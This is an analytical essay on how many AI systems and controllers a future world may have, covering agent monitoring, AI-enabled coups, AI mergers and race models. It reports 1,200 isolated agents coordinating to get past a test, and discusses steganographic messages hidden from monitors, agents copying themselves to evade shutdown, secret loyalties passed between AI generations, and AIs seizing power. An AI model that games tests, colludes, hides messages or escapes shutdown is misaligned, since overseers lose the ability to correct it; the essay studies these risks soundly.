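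Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected something much smaller. She thought a few agents might have broken out separately, one agent might have launched several helpers, or OpenAI might have set up the test for a team. Instead, the investigators found 1,200 separate agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another.

One company controlled all of these agents, so rivalry between controllers can't explain the incident. OpenAI had also given the agents no permitted way to cooperate, the arrangement that should have made a coalition least likely. The incident is good evidence that large groups of current agents can coordinate against their controller's wishes. It is weaker evidence that agents would form a coalition to gain power, since these agents were trying to get past a test. They also had the same task, and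 agents with unrelated tasks might have had less reason to cooperate.

A controller may also want its AIs to cooperate. In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which nine of its agents worked on an AI safety problem and shared their findings in a forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap they were working on, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. A company that banned all contact between its agents would avoid some dangerous coalitions but also lose results like this one.

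Companies therefore have a reason to let agents communicate and to monitor what they send. Critch and Krueger suggest training agents to write messages that people can understand. A person could occasionally read a message, and training would penalise the agents if the person couldn't understand it. But the agents might learn to write messages that satisfy the reader without informing them. They might also learn *steganography*, hiding one message inside another that looks innocent.

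Even someone who could read every message might misjudge the agents' relationships. Critch and Krueger give the example of Alice, who insists on checking a newsletter before Bob sends it, though Bob thinks this is unnecessary. She may doubt his judgement or his loyalty, or she may trust him completely and want other people to know she has approved the newsletter. An observer who could only label the pair "cooperative" or "competitive" would miss most of this. Relationships in a group of AI systems may be even harder to describe, and a controller who can't describe them will struggle to notice a dangerous one in time.

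### Who watches thirty thousand agents?

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions from August that Anthropic examined. The system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of the most serious.

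People therefore look at about one in every 2,000 of the transcripts the system flags, and the machines select which ones. The figures are Anthropic's own and don't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed. But people probably couldn't read much more of what 30,000 agents do, so most of the supervision has to be automatic.

Critch and Krueger propose a hierarchy like that of a large company. A chief executive can't follow the work of thousands of employees, so she reads summaries from a few managers, who read summaries from the people below them. AI systems could fill the middle ranks and pass reports upwards. The method scales well because each new layer multiplies the number of agents that the person at the top can oversee. However, a report at any layer may be a plausible excuse rather than a true account.

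The organisation then has to decide how many of the supervisors should be human. Suppose each supervisor can oversee ten subordinates. A fleet of 30,000 agents needs 3,000 supervisors in the lowest rank, then 300, then 30, then 3, and one at the top, for a total of 3,334. If humans fill only the top two ranks, the organisation needs four people.

Critch and Krueger would prefer to have people at most or all levels of the hierarchy. This would preserve jobs and skills, and existing law already covers people with responsibilities in a hierarchy, including how to punish them. But 3,334 salaries cost far more than four, people are slow, and some institutions may prefer to have nobody they could hold accountable. Critch and Krueger also point out that human supervisors are little help if they don't think about unprecedented disasters or are uncomfortable mentioning them.

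A controller who notices something wrong can order the whole fleet to stop, and no other stakeholder can object. But an order that is safe to give one agent may be dangerous to give all of them at once. A hospital can manage if one doctor is off sick, but not if every doctor is. It may be worse if only some of the agents stop, because the others may depend on them. If all the air traffic controllers went home, for example, pilots couldn't take off safely and would need to be grounded too.

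An agent might also copy its code to another machine before it shuts down, so it would be unclear whether the controller had stopped the agent. Critch and Krueger list the difficulties in this part of the problem but don't propose any research directions for it.

### When a ruler no longer needs people

Suppose the controller solves all these problems, so that the agents don't interfere with each other, form no secret coalitions, and stop when told. Everyone else then has to worry about what the controller will do with the agents.

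In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed help from many people, any of whom could refuse. The forum post *AI-enabled coups* observes that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. The full report behind that post, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group or even one person could take power without persuading anyone else to help. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and Davidson and colleagues think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

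A rough calculation shows that a plot is much less likely to be exposed when fewer people know about it. Suppose a plot needs 5,000 people, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.7%. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people have to know, the chance is about 99%. Using copies of one model in place of the other 4,990 people doesn't provide 4,990 independent chances of an objection, because copies with the same training and instructions tend to behave alike.

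Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make coups easier. In one, institutions openly give their leaders AI systems that are loyal only to those leaders. For example, a president might insist that military robots put presidential orders above the law. After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience would have less effect because the new ruler could replace the strikers. The ruler could also replace the supporters who had helped with the coup.

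AI systems can also have secret loyalties. A system might seem to serve the public while working for whoever tampered with its training. This is especially dangerous when AI systems help build their successors, because a chief executive could have each generation pass the loyalty to the next until it reached systems that the army used. Critch and Krueger asked how an AI system could reliably pass on a purpose, such as protecting humanity, to every system it helps create. They warned that the same methods would work for other purposes, and a secret loyalty is one example.

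Finally, a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning or breaking into computers. They might keep others from using it for reasons that sound sensible, such as security. They could then use it to build weapons, take over existing military systems, or get excellent advice on seizing power by more traditional means.

These advantages could help with different kinds of takeover. Wiblin (2025) and Davidson discuss three in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*. Plotters could turn a country's existing armed forces against its government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to gradually dismantle the checks on their power.

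In all of these cases, every AI system may be perfectly aligned with its controller. The robot soldiers do what the president wants, and the tampered system does what the chief executive wants. Research that makes AI systems more faithful to whoever gives them orders would not prevent such a coup and could make one easier, since a plotter can do more with reliable soldiers.

### Can anyone stop an AI-enabled coup?

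Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to build systems that follow the law, refuse to help with a coup, and refuse to put hidden loyalties into other systems. Since copies tend to behave alike, training one rule well could make a whole fleet refuse. But the rule has to cover crises in which both sides claim to be the lawful government and accuse each other of staging a coup. If the systems obey whoever holds office, the officeholder can use them as a weapon, but letting them decide who is legitimate takes a great deal of power away from people.

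Training AIs to follow rules won't help if the person in charge can change the training. Davidson and colleagues therefore want outside groups to inspect the models, data and code for secret loyalties, and they want security that even senior executives can't get around. Critch and Krueger mention the possibility of an AI system that infers whom to be loyal to from the whole history of the people and institutions that helped create it, instead of reading a name from a file. One person might then find it harder to redirect the system, but nobody knows how to build such a system reliably.

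The remedy for exclusive access is sharing. Companies would give several independent institutions access to their best systems, governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person would command enough military AI to carry out a coup. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Davidson also discussed using AI to preserve checks and balances. A legislature with good AI systems might notice a plot that its human staff would miss. Sharing also creates risks, because each new institution with access to dangerous capabilities could misuse them or lose them to thieves.

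Sceptics can reply that the danger is far off, because a ruler would have to replace an enormous number of people. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Raj reports that the company's AI model, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. If an AI company still needs its staff, an army presumably needs its soldiers even more. But Claude's share rose quickly, and a plotter doesn't have to replace everybody. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

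The plotter's AI systems might also keep the power for themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* notes that if the systems seized a country and handed it to the person who had asked for it, that would suggest alignment was working. But the plotter would have to trust the systems with the takeover, and couldn't easily use people to keep them in check while it happened. The commenter concludes that an attempted human coup would make it much easier for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. This gives a selfish plotter good reason to hesitate, but one who was wrongly confident in the systems would go ahead anyway.

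The most hopeful objection is that human cooperation was never a very reliable safeguard. Soldiers and officials have helped with many coups, out of loyalty or because they expected to be on the winning side. An army of machines that refused every illegal order would be harder to misuse than most human armies. Whether a country gets such an army depends on who trains the machines and who can check the training, and the small group that the refusals are meant to stop could be doing both.

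## Do the two counts rise and fall together?

A single axis can be useful even though the number of AI systems and the number of controllers can differ in principle. If worlds with more AI systems nearly always have more controllers, we would get most of the information from one number alone.

### Four ways to leave single/single

Critch and Krueger make the best argument for this view, although they made it for another purpose. In their *multiplicity thesis*, they propose that soon after people learn how to make one powerful AI system serve one stakeholder well, others will probably have reasons to seek a share of control over the system or to reproduce its capabilities.

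Suppose one laboratory alone controls the only powerful AI system, so both counts start at one. The thesis includes four ways this could change.

| What happens | Example | Controllers afterwards | AI systems afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders seek a share of control | The government obtains a veto | 2 | 1 |
| The creators fall out | The laboratory's board splits into two camps | 2 | 1 |
| The creators sell copies | Ten firms each buy one | 11 | 11 |
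| Rivals replicate the system | A second laboratory builds its own | 2 | 2 |

The first two lead to multi/single and the last two to multi/multi. The owners of a shared system can also sell copies of it, and rivals can imitate it, so multi/single tends to turn into multi/multi. If the thesis is right, a world with several controllers and one AI system is a stage on the way to a world with many of both. The change to multi/multi could be very fast. Critch and Krueger point out that if a company solves the single/single problem and releases the result to several customers, it immediately creates a multi/multi situation.

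None of the four routes leads to single/multi, because in the thesis every new AI system comes with a new owner, either a customer or a rival. A laboratory that made ten copies of its AI system and kept them all would be an example of single/multi, with eleven systems and one controller. Critch and Krueger put single/multi between single/single and multi/multi when they describe how research on one cell helps with the next. That order makes sense for research, but the scenarios may not occur in that order.

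The thesis is also about incentives, which governments sometimes override. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. Critch and Krueger cite this as a reason for optimism about coordination, but contrast it with the First World War, when generals had machine guns and mustard gas before they knew how to fight a war with them. If governments treated powerful AI as they treated those chemicals, sales and imitation might add very few systems.

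### How quickly rivals catch up

So far, they have not treated it that way, and rivals have quickly matched one another's models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than fifty tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between then and June 2026, seventeen other models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days.

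These figures are for models, and the leading company changed less often. OpenAI took the lead from Anthropic in September 2024. On Epoch AI's list of record-holders, Google then led in March 2025 and OpenAI again in April. Google led once more in November, and OpenAI regained the lead in December and kept it until at least June 2026, replacing its own best model three times. Each replacement added a new AI system but no new controller. On the day of one of these replacements, Anthropic released a model that scored 0.3 points less than OpenAI's.

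Still, the leader's rivals were close behind. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error. At least nine companies, five American and four Chinese, had a model within about 12 points of the top. Epoch AI found that the highest score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so all nine were less than a year's progress apart.

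Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with suitable computers run a copy. Epoch AI estimated that from January to late May 2026, the best of these open-weight models was on average four months behind the leading model, compared with three months in a previous study of 2023 to October 2025. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier leading model if the earlier one was not clearly better. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher raises the delay to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year, which suggests that six months is nearer the truth than four. The real delay may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

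Publishing a model's weights raises both the number of AI systems and the number of people who control them more than selling access does. A company that sells access still shares control of every copy. Once the weights are public, the company can't recall them, and whoever runs a copy has sole control of it.

The number of projects that openly aim for superintelligence has also increased markedly, according to *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026). They include projects at new companies devoted to superintelligence and at established ones such as Meta and Alibaba. The paper doesn't give a total, and an announced aim is weak evidence that a project will succeed.

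All this supports the thesis if the controllers are companies, but the evidence looks different if they are governments. Epoch AI found that every model to take the lead since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to fourteen. A single government has therefore had jurisdiction over the leading model throughout, while the number of companies and models near the front has grown.

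### Many users, many agents, one company

The two counts rise together across the industry, because each leading company trains its own models, but not within a single company. The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform all have the same controller, and adding another 30,000 would not change that.

A popular chatbot is harder to classify. Suppose a company offers one model to a million people and runs a separate copy for each. If we count the model as one AI system and the users as its stakeholders, this is multi/single. If we count every copy as a system and only the company as a controller, it is single/multi. If we also count each user as a weak controller, since users can instruct their own copies, it is multi/multi.

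The strength of the correlation depends on what researchers count. If they count copies and users, they would find an almost perfect correlation, because every new user comes with a new copy. But they would find hardly any between copies and companies, because a company could gain a million users, and so a million copies, while the number of companies stayed the same. Anyone defending the single axis therefore has to choose a way of counting first, and that choice may settle the question before anyone looks at the data.

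The two counts may also behave differently in future. Nearly every powerful AI system today has an owner who can switch it off. In the scenarios that worry people most, such as one in which directors lose control of automated companies, the number of AI systems grows while the number of people who control them falls to zero.

### Rival AIs that become one

The number of independent AIs could also fall while the number of people with a stake in them stayed the same. Suppose two rival governments each have a powerful AI, and the two AIs agree to replace their separate goals with a single compromise. There would then be one independent AI instead of two, but both governments would still have a stake in it.

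People disagree about whether a world like this is unipolar. On one view, a world is multipolar if it contains agents whose values differ appreciably. Small differences in training might be enough to make AIs' values differ this much, just as people with nearly identical genes have very different politics. Two AIs with such different values would still be two powers if they agreed not to fight, and would become one only if they merged completely. On another view, polarity matters only because of the danger of conflict. AIs with slightly different values would then count as separate powers only if there were a serious chance that they would fight or fail to cooperate, and a treaty they were sure to keep would make them one power, as a merger would. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same events and still disagree about whether the future will be multipolar.

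*Paths to singleton* describes how such a merger might work as a negotiated surrender. A stronger AI could conquer a weaker one, but it offers terms instead because fighting would use up resources. If the weaker AI has 30% of the pair's resources, the stronger one changes its own goals so that it will devote between 0% and 30% of the combined total to what the weaker one wanted. At 30% the stronger AI would gain nothing from the deal, and at 0% the weaker AI would do no better than if it had fought and lost.

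The outcome depends on how much a fight would destroy. Suppose the stronger of the two AIs has 70 units of resources and the weaker has 30, and that the stronger would certainly win a fight that destroyed 20. It would have 80 after the fight, so it would accept any deal that gave it at least 80, which would leave the weaker AI with at most 20. But if the weaker AI could make its computers and software useless to anyone who captured them, the stronger AI would do better to keep its own 70 than to fight, and the weaker AI could hold out for nearly all of its 30.

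The new goal is much like the weighted sum that Alice and Bob gave their robot, with the agreed shares as weights. If the two AIs had different expectations about the future, they might also want those shares to depend on what happens.

Dividing the gains may be easier than ensuring that the stronger AI keeps its promise. *Paths to singleton* suggests that the AIs could rely on reputation or bind themselves by changing their own goals. Reputation would help little after the last merger, because there would be no other AIs left to make deals with. A change of goals is harder to fake if each AI can inspect the other's code, but the weaker AI may not understand the code, and the stronger one may have hidden an unchanged copy of itself elsewhere. Governments have similar trouble verifying arms treaties, even though missiles are much easier to recognise than goals.

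The number of human controllers after the merger depends on whether the governments agreed to it. If both governments approved it and could still stop the combined AI, the world would have gone from multi/multi to multi/single, the reverse of what the multiplicity thesis leads us to expect. If the AIs merged in secret, it might be that neither government could stop the combined AI, and the number of controllers would then be zero. If the combined AI ran as thousands of copies, the number of AI systems might not have fallen.

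### From many powers to one

According to *Paths to singleton*, a multipolar world may last or turn into a singleton, but a singleton will not turn back, because it would have the motive and the means to suppress any rival. If that is right, even a small yearly risk adds up. If a multipolar world has a 2% chance each year of becoming a singleton, the chance that it does so within a century is about 87%.

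Much of this result comes from the assumption that singletons are permanent. If a singleton also had a 2% chance of breaking up each year, the world would be multipolar half the time in the long run. Permanence is most plausible for a single superintelligent agent with fixed goals. A world government run by people could split into two camps. Amadori and colleagues doubt that a state that won an AI race would be internally stable, since whoever controlled its AI could overthrow the government. But a successful coup would still leave one top-level power. The world would become multipolar again only if the losing side kept enough strength to resist.

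It is also unclear how a singleton would arise. *Paths to singleton* says this depends largely on whether progress in AI spreads. If developers earn most by selling each improvement as soon as they have it, their rivals can buy it and nobody gets far ahead. If the leading project does better by keeping its improvements and using them to make its own AI smarter, it may pull away from everyone else, though leaks and imitation make that harder. Today's companies mostly sell access to their models, which favours a multipolar world. But outsiders can only compare released models, so they would not see a company's lead grow if it began keeping its best work to itself.

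Some people expect the first country or company whose AI can do most AI research to pull ahead suddenly. In this view, which Amadori and colleagues call the *dominance doctrine*, even a small initial lead would reinforce itself until it became what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

A growing gap in ability is not enough for this argument. If two projects follow the same accelerating course seven weeks apart, the gap between them keeps growing, but the second project is still only seven weeks behind. The leader wins only if it can do something decisive in those weeks. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an AI with a seven-week lead over a rival that needs three weeks to prepare its defences has to get its attack ready in less than ten weeks. The short leads between today's AI models don't rule out such an attack, but it would have to be fast.

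One commenter on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an online exchange with the well-known writer on AI risk, doubted that any AI would get very far ahead of the rest. The commenter expected other countries to notice and intervene, as they do when a state tries to build nuclear weapons. The commenter added that people could run several AIs with different values and have them watch one another, and that all of them would depend on humans for electricity and hardware for some time.

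Another commenter replied that the Spanish conquistadors fought each other throughout their conquests, yet still subdued populations at least a thousand times their number by getting local allies to fight for them. Similarly, American and Chinese AIs might each tell the people on their own side that the other AI was worse, and most people would obey out of fear until one AI or a coalition of AIs won. The first commenter objected that the Spanish had met societies long cut off from their technology, which would be unusual now. The British conquest of India is a better precedent in that respect, because it followed more than a century of trade. The first commenter conceded that countries in an arms race might neglect the extra AIs meant to keep watch, because supervision would slow them down.

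In the conquistador scenario, humans are divided throughout, which allows the AIs to win. The number of top-level powers falls to one and the number of controllers to zero. The number of AI systems probably rises, because the winner can run copies of itself on every computer it captures.

### When one axis is enough

The two counts are strongly correlated among the companies that train the leading models. Each company has its own models, and most advances reach a competitor within months. Calling the present situation multipolar is accurate enough for estimating how soon a second company will match a new model, or how much pressure companies feel to release their models early.

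The axis is much less useful to someone who wants to know how many people could stop a dangerous system, because companies can add agents without adding anyone who controls them. It is least reliable for the long-run future, which is what people most often use it to discuss. AIs may eventually merge, escape human control or conquer one another, and any of these can change one count without changing the other. Even if the nine companies near the top merged in an ordinary business deal and kept all their AI systems running, the number of controllers would fall from nine to one while the number of systems stayed the same.

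## Which conclusions about risk change when the counts are separated?

A merger of all the leading AI companies could reduce some risks and increase others. It would end the competition between them, but their AI systems might come to share the same faults, and fewer people would be able to correct them. Many familiar conclusions about singletons and multipolar worlds depend on only one of these effects.

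### Arms races and eggs in one basket

Bostrom's reasons for wanting a good singleton all concern problems that independent powers may be unable to solve among themselves. Arms races are expensive even if nobody goes to war, and future weapons could cause human extinction. A race to colonise space could burn up resources across the cosmos, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts. Competition might also favour whatever spreads fastest until little that people value is left, but a singleton could change the rules so that other traits succeed.

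These arguments depend on the number of top-level powers. Two rival states that shared a single AI system but kept their own armies could continue their arms race. A world government could end the race regardless of how many AI systems existed, even if there were none. The number of controllers hardly matters either, because a world government could overrule its ministries however many of them controlled an AI system.

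Another of Bostrom's reasons, preventing extreme inequality, fits the pattern less well. An existing singleton could stop a small group from using a decisive technological lead against everyone else, but Bostrom admits that the group might form a singleton of its own. Both cases have one power at the top, but they differ in how many people have a say in what it does and in whom it serves.

Who controls a singleton may depend on how it forms. Bostrom thinks that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form one eventually, partly because people have organised themselves into larger and larger groups, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and regional alliances. Governments might create a singleton by treaty, perhaps after a catastrophe, as they founded the League of Nations and the United Nations after the two world wars, and would presumably insist on keeping some control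 over it. A laboratory that took over the world after a breakthrough would not have to share control, and might lose it to its own AI.

Bostrom's main argument against a singleton is that everything would depend on it. Individual states can also go bad, but other states limit the damage. If a country adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals may overtake it, foreign armies may intervene, some of its people may leave, and its reformers can copy what works elsewhere. None of this would help against a bad singleton, which might also use surveillance and mind control to make itself permanent.

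The risk of everything failing at once depends on how many faults different parts of the world share. Suppose two powers each rely on an AI system to manage their food supply, and each system has a 1% chance of failing disastrously in a given year. The chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01% if the failures are independent, but 1% if both powers run the same model and any failure affects both copies. A multipolar world can therefore still be vulnerable to a single fault. A singleton can reduce this vulnerability by diversifying. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies and regions, and it could also buy its AI from different developers.

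The other worry is that nobody could correct a failure. People lose emigration and foreign intervention as remedies once there is only one top-level power, because both require somewhere outside its reach. They don't necessarily lose elections, courts or strikes. A world republic and an escaped AI that ruled the world would both be singletons, but people could replace only the republic's government, by voting it out. Even the republic's voters might lose their power in an AI-enabled coup. Bostrom's argument is strongest when a singleton has one controller or none, and much weaker when many people can correct it.

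### What if one AI in ten is aligned?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humanity would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates. People might also protect themselves by joining coalitions of AIs, as small states ally with larger ones.

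The preference for several superintelligences over one is tentative. A group of superintelligences might fight long wars and kill human bystanders, even if many of the AIs were aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single AI.

The thought experiment assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of ten is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and with a thousand it is almost 100%. But copies of a model have the same weights, and a developer's different models usually come from similar data and methods, so if one is misaligned, the rest probably are too.

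Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't include developers in the example, but it is easy to add them. In the extreme case, all of a developer's AIs are aligned or none are. With *D* developers whose results are independent, the chance that at least one AI is aligned is

1 − 0.9ᴰ.

If a thousand AIs all come from one developer, the chance is still only 10%, the same as for a lone superintelligence. With three developers it is 27%, and with ten it is 65%, however many copies each makes. The chance depends on the number of independent attempts at alignment, which may be smaller than the number of developers because companies read the same research and hire one another's staff.

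One aligned AI among a thousand probably can't keep anybody safe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a "critical mass" of aligned superintelligences, but don't say how many that would be. The chance of reaching critical mass depends surprisingly strongly on that number. The next table gives the chance for various thresholds with a thousand AIs, which are divided equally among the developers when there are three.

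| Share of the AIs that must be aligned | One developer | Three developers | A thousand independent AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 27% | Almost 100% |
| 30% | 10% | 27% | Almost zero |
| More than half | 10% | 2.8% | Almost zero |

The average number of aligned AIs is a hundred in every column. With a thousand independent AIs, the actual number will be close to that average, so whether the outcome is excellent or disastrous depends on whether a hundred are enough. If humanity needs most of the AIs to be aligned, it is best off with a single developer, whose AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned. So the case for multipolarity requires that there be many independent AIs and that a fairly small minority of aligned ones can protect people from the rest.

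It is hard to know whether they could. The unaligned AIs might want such different things that they spent their time opposing each other, which would make the aligned ones useful allies. Or the unaligned AIs might agree to divide the world among themselves. Aligned AIs might also be individually weaker, because they have to respect human values and their rivals don't. Researchers call this disadvantage an *alignment tax*.

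It also matters whom the AIs are aligned with. In the thought experiment, an aligned AI shares the values of humanity. In practice, a developer might succeed only in making its AIs loyal to itself. If three dictators each had a perfectly loyal AI, everyone else would still have no AI advocating for them.

The example also assumes that the AIs act for themselves, so the number of controllers is zero. If a developer could still correct its AIs, a shared fault would have one advantage, because the developer could fix a thousand copies with one update.

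### Copies make poor defenders

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein spend most of their paper on how likely a multipolar outcome is. Their condition for a unipolar outcome is that attack time is shorter than lag plus defence time (AT < LT + DT). This doesn't include the time an AI takes to become able to attack or defend. If this takeoff lasts TT for both AIs, the first can attack after TT + AT and the second can defend after LT + TT + DT, so TT cancels out.

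This puts Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein at odds with *Superintelligence*, which suggests that the leading project's advantage will grow if the takeoff starts slowly and then speeds up. In their basic model, an attack succeeds if it comes before the defence is ready and fails otherwise, however much more capable the attacker is. A much more capable attacker might well break through a finished defence, a possibility they recognise and leave for later work.

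The model doesn't require exact estimates of any of the times. The first AI wins if either the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects the second AI to be months behind and attacks to take only days might put the probability that the lag is longer than the attack time at 92%. The probability of a unipolar outcome is then at least 92%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attackers may well have the advantage when neither side has invested much. Suppose an attacker and a defender each have time to find one flaw in the defender's software. They will probably find different flaws, so the defender will fix one and the attacker will exploit the other. With more resources, the defender might find nearly all the flaws, and the advantage could shift to the defender.

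Adding more AIs makes it harder for one to win outright, since it has to defeat every rival. It also gives each AI more potential enemies, and so a stronger reason to prepare a defence. Uncertainty about who is ahead also strengthens that reason, because an AI that wrongly believes it is first may be attacked while it is still preparing its own attack.

Extra rival AIs provide much less protection if they are copies of one another. If an attacker has a 70% chance of defeating each of five AIs and their defences are independent, its chance of defeating all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the five run the same software, a method that works on one will probably work on the others, so the chance of defeating all five may be close to 70%. If the copies also share a goal, they may already be a single power.

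More independent developers would do more for multipolarity than more copies of the same AI, but they would also add risks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that with more projects, humanity is less likely to decide never to build power-seeking AI and will find it harder to detect and disable such AIs. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of not building a dangerous AI, the chance that none of them builds one is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten. Adding developers also raises the chance that at least one of them builds an aligned AI.

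Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that encouraging more projects would make humanity safer overall. They are more confident in measures that make AIs less willing to attack, such as making failed attacks worse for the attacker or keeping each AI unsure of its rivals' abilities. These measures don't require more AIs or developers.

### More controllers, less racing

In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team builds its own AI, and adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. But if the parties could share control of one system, as Critch and Krueger propose, increasing the number of people who control it could reduce racing.

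Suppose two teams each want as much control over powerful AI as possible, and both know that a race would carry a 40% risk of disaster, while a joint project would carry a 10% risk. If they agree that the first team has a 60% chance of winning the race, it can expect 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the control, and the second team can expect 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. In a joint project with votes split 60 to 40, they can expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so both teams are better off working together.

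If each team is 80% sure it would win, each expects 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 from racing but only 0.45 from an equal share of the joint project, so both choose to race. At least one of them must be overconfident. Critch and Krueger imagine a trusted third party that would help such teams agree on who was likely to win. The teams could then combine their efforts, with slightly more influence for the probable winner.

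Competing companies can't simply agree to share control, because competition law exists to stop them from gaining too much power over everyone else. Critch and Krueger consider this a serious problem. They also warn that partners who depend on each other may fail together, and that people who start to see themselves as one group may stop questioning its beliefs.

More overseers don't necessarily mean better oversight. Established companies often influence regulators, who may then write rules that are lenient for those companies and strict for newcomers. Giving millions of people a say in what a laboratory does could change its behaviour a lot, since most of them don't want its research to kill them. But they may know little about the details, so how the oversight works may matter more than how many people take part.

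Joint control of one system also does not prevent dangers that arise between projects. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, one group runs an AI system that is harmless because it lacks some crucial ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm that provides it. The first group's system learns of the algorithm and becomes unstoppable. Each group may have supervised its own work carefully, but nobody was responsible for how the two projects might interact.

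Critch and Krueger discuss organisations that would exist mainly to protect humanity from extinction. These could track who could manufacture destructive technology, forecast dangerous inventions, warn of conflicts between powerful states or AI systems, and help to shut down systems that had become a threat. Such an organisation could do a lot of harm if the wrong people controlled it, so many countries would want a share in running it. If they couldn't agree on how to share it, they might never build it, so several controllers may be necessary for the system to exist at all.

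### Should there be only one project?

A government could try to stop its AI companies from racing by merging them into a single national project. This might reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it would also concentrate a lot of power in one place. The race model gives a rough idea of the first effect.

Of the nine companies near the front in 2026, five were American and four were Chinese. Suppose they behave like the teams in the version of the model where nobody knows anyone's capability, and that maximum capability and enmity both equal 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams.

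| Who is racing | Number of teams | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All nine companies separately | 9 | 89% |
| One American project and four Chinese companies | 5 | 80% |
| One American project and one Chinese project | 2 | 50% |

The American merger achieves fairly little while the Chinese companies continue to race, and most of the improvement comes when China merges its companies too. The numbers illustrate this pattern and are not forecasts.

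Even that improvement could disappear if the national projects were more hostile to each other than the companies they replaced. In the model, nine companies with an enmity of 2/9 would choose a safety level of one half, the same as two national projects with an enmity of 1. Companies competing for customers may well mind a rival's success less than governments preparing for war.

A merger also reduces the number of independent attempts at alignment. If each of five companies has a 10% chance of producing aligned AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. A single project would have to raise its own chance from 10% to 41% to match that. It might make up some of the difference by spending more time on safety and bringing the best researchers together. But if a single misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, all five would have to be aligned, and the chance of that is only one in 100,000.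 In that case, a single project with a 10% chance would be far better.

The effect on power depends on who controls the project. If one president or chief executive controls it, a coup becomes easier, because nobody else in the country has comparable AI. If several governments or public bodies control it together and each can stop it, power may be less concentrated than when each company had its own system. A government might also keep five companies separate but gain the power to command them all. The companies could still race one another for contracts, so the country would face the dangers of both racing and concentrated power.

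The question "One project or several?" is therefore incomplete, because it covers how many groups are building AI but not how many can decide what the AI does. Critch and Krueger's suggestion that the world might build at most one very powerful system, or none, also leaves this open. A single system would have no others to fight or conspire with, but everyone would depend on one attempt at alignment and on whoever controlled the result. Building none would avoid both problems, provided that every potential developer kept to an agreement not to build one.

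### Is it enough to align each AI with its owner?

Separating the counts would matter much less if people could solve the single/single problem and then settle the rest by ordinary means, such as laws, treaties and negotiation. Critch and Krueger call this the optimistic view. As examples of successful cooperation, they mention the treaty that protected the ozone layer and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has agreed on many of the internet's technical standards without a formal hierarchy.

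The pessimistic view is that people with such powerful assistants would struggle to coordinate. Critch and Krueger ask us to imagine that, ten years from now, half of all humans can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might improve enormously, but if the fastest-growing industries were also the most polluting, they might ruin the environment very quickly. Many people might also try to seize power in the confusion. If a parliament of ordinary people debated a law for a month, the fast thinkers would have the equivalent of more than eighty years to find ways around it.

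Critch and Krueger favour precaution without saying which view is right. They want researchers to work on multi/multi delegation before the world needs the results. They suggest that the most useful pessimists are those who stop their own predictions from coming true. Societies usually learn from their mistakes with a new technology, but nobody could learn from one that caused human extinction.

They also warn that progress on the single/single problem can make things worse. A developer that trusts its system more may release it sooner, which puts more pressure on its rivals and leaves less time to study how the copies will interact. Research on the single/single problem still helps with the harder cases, but only if people have time to study those cases before they release the system.

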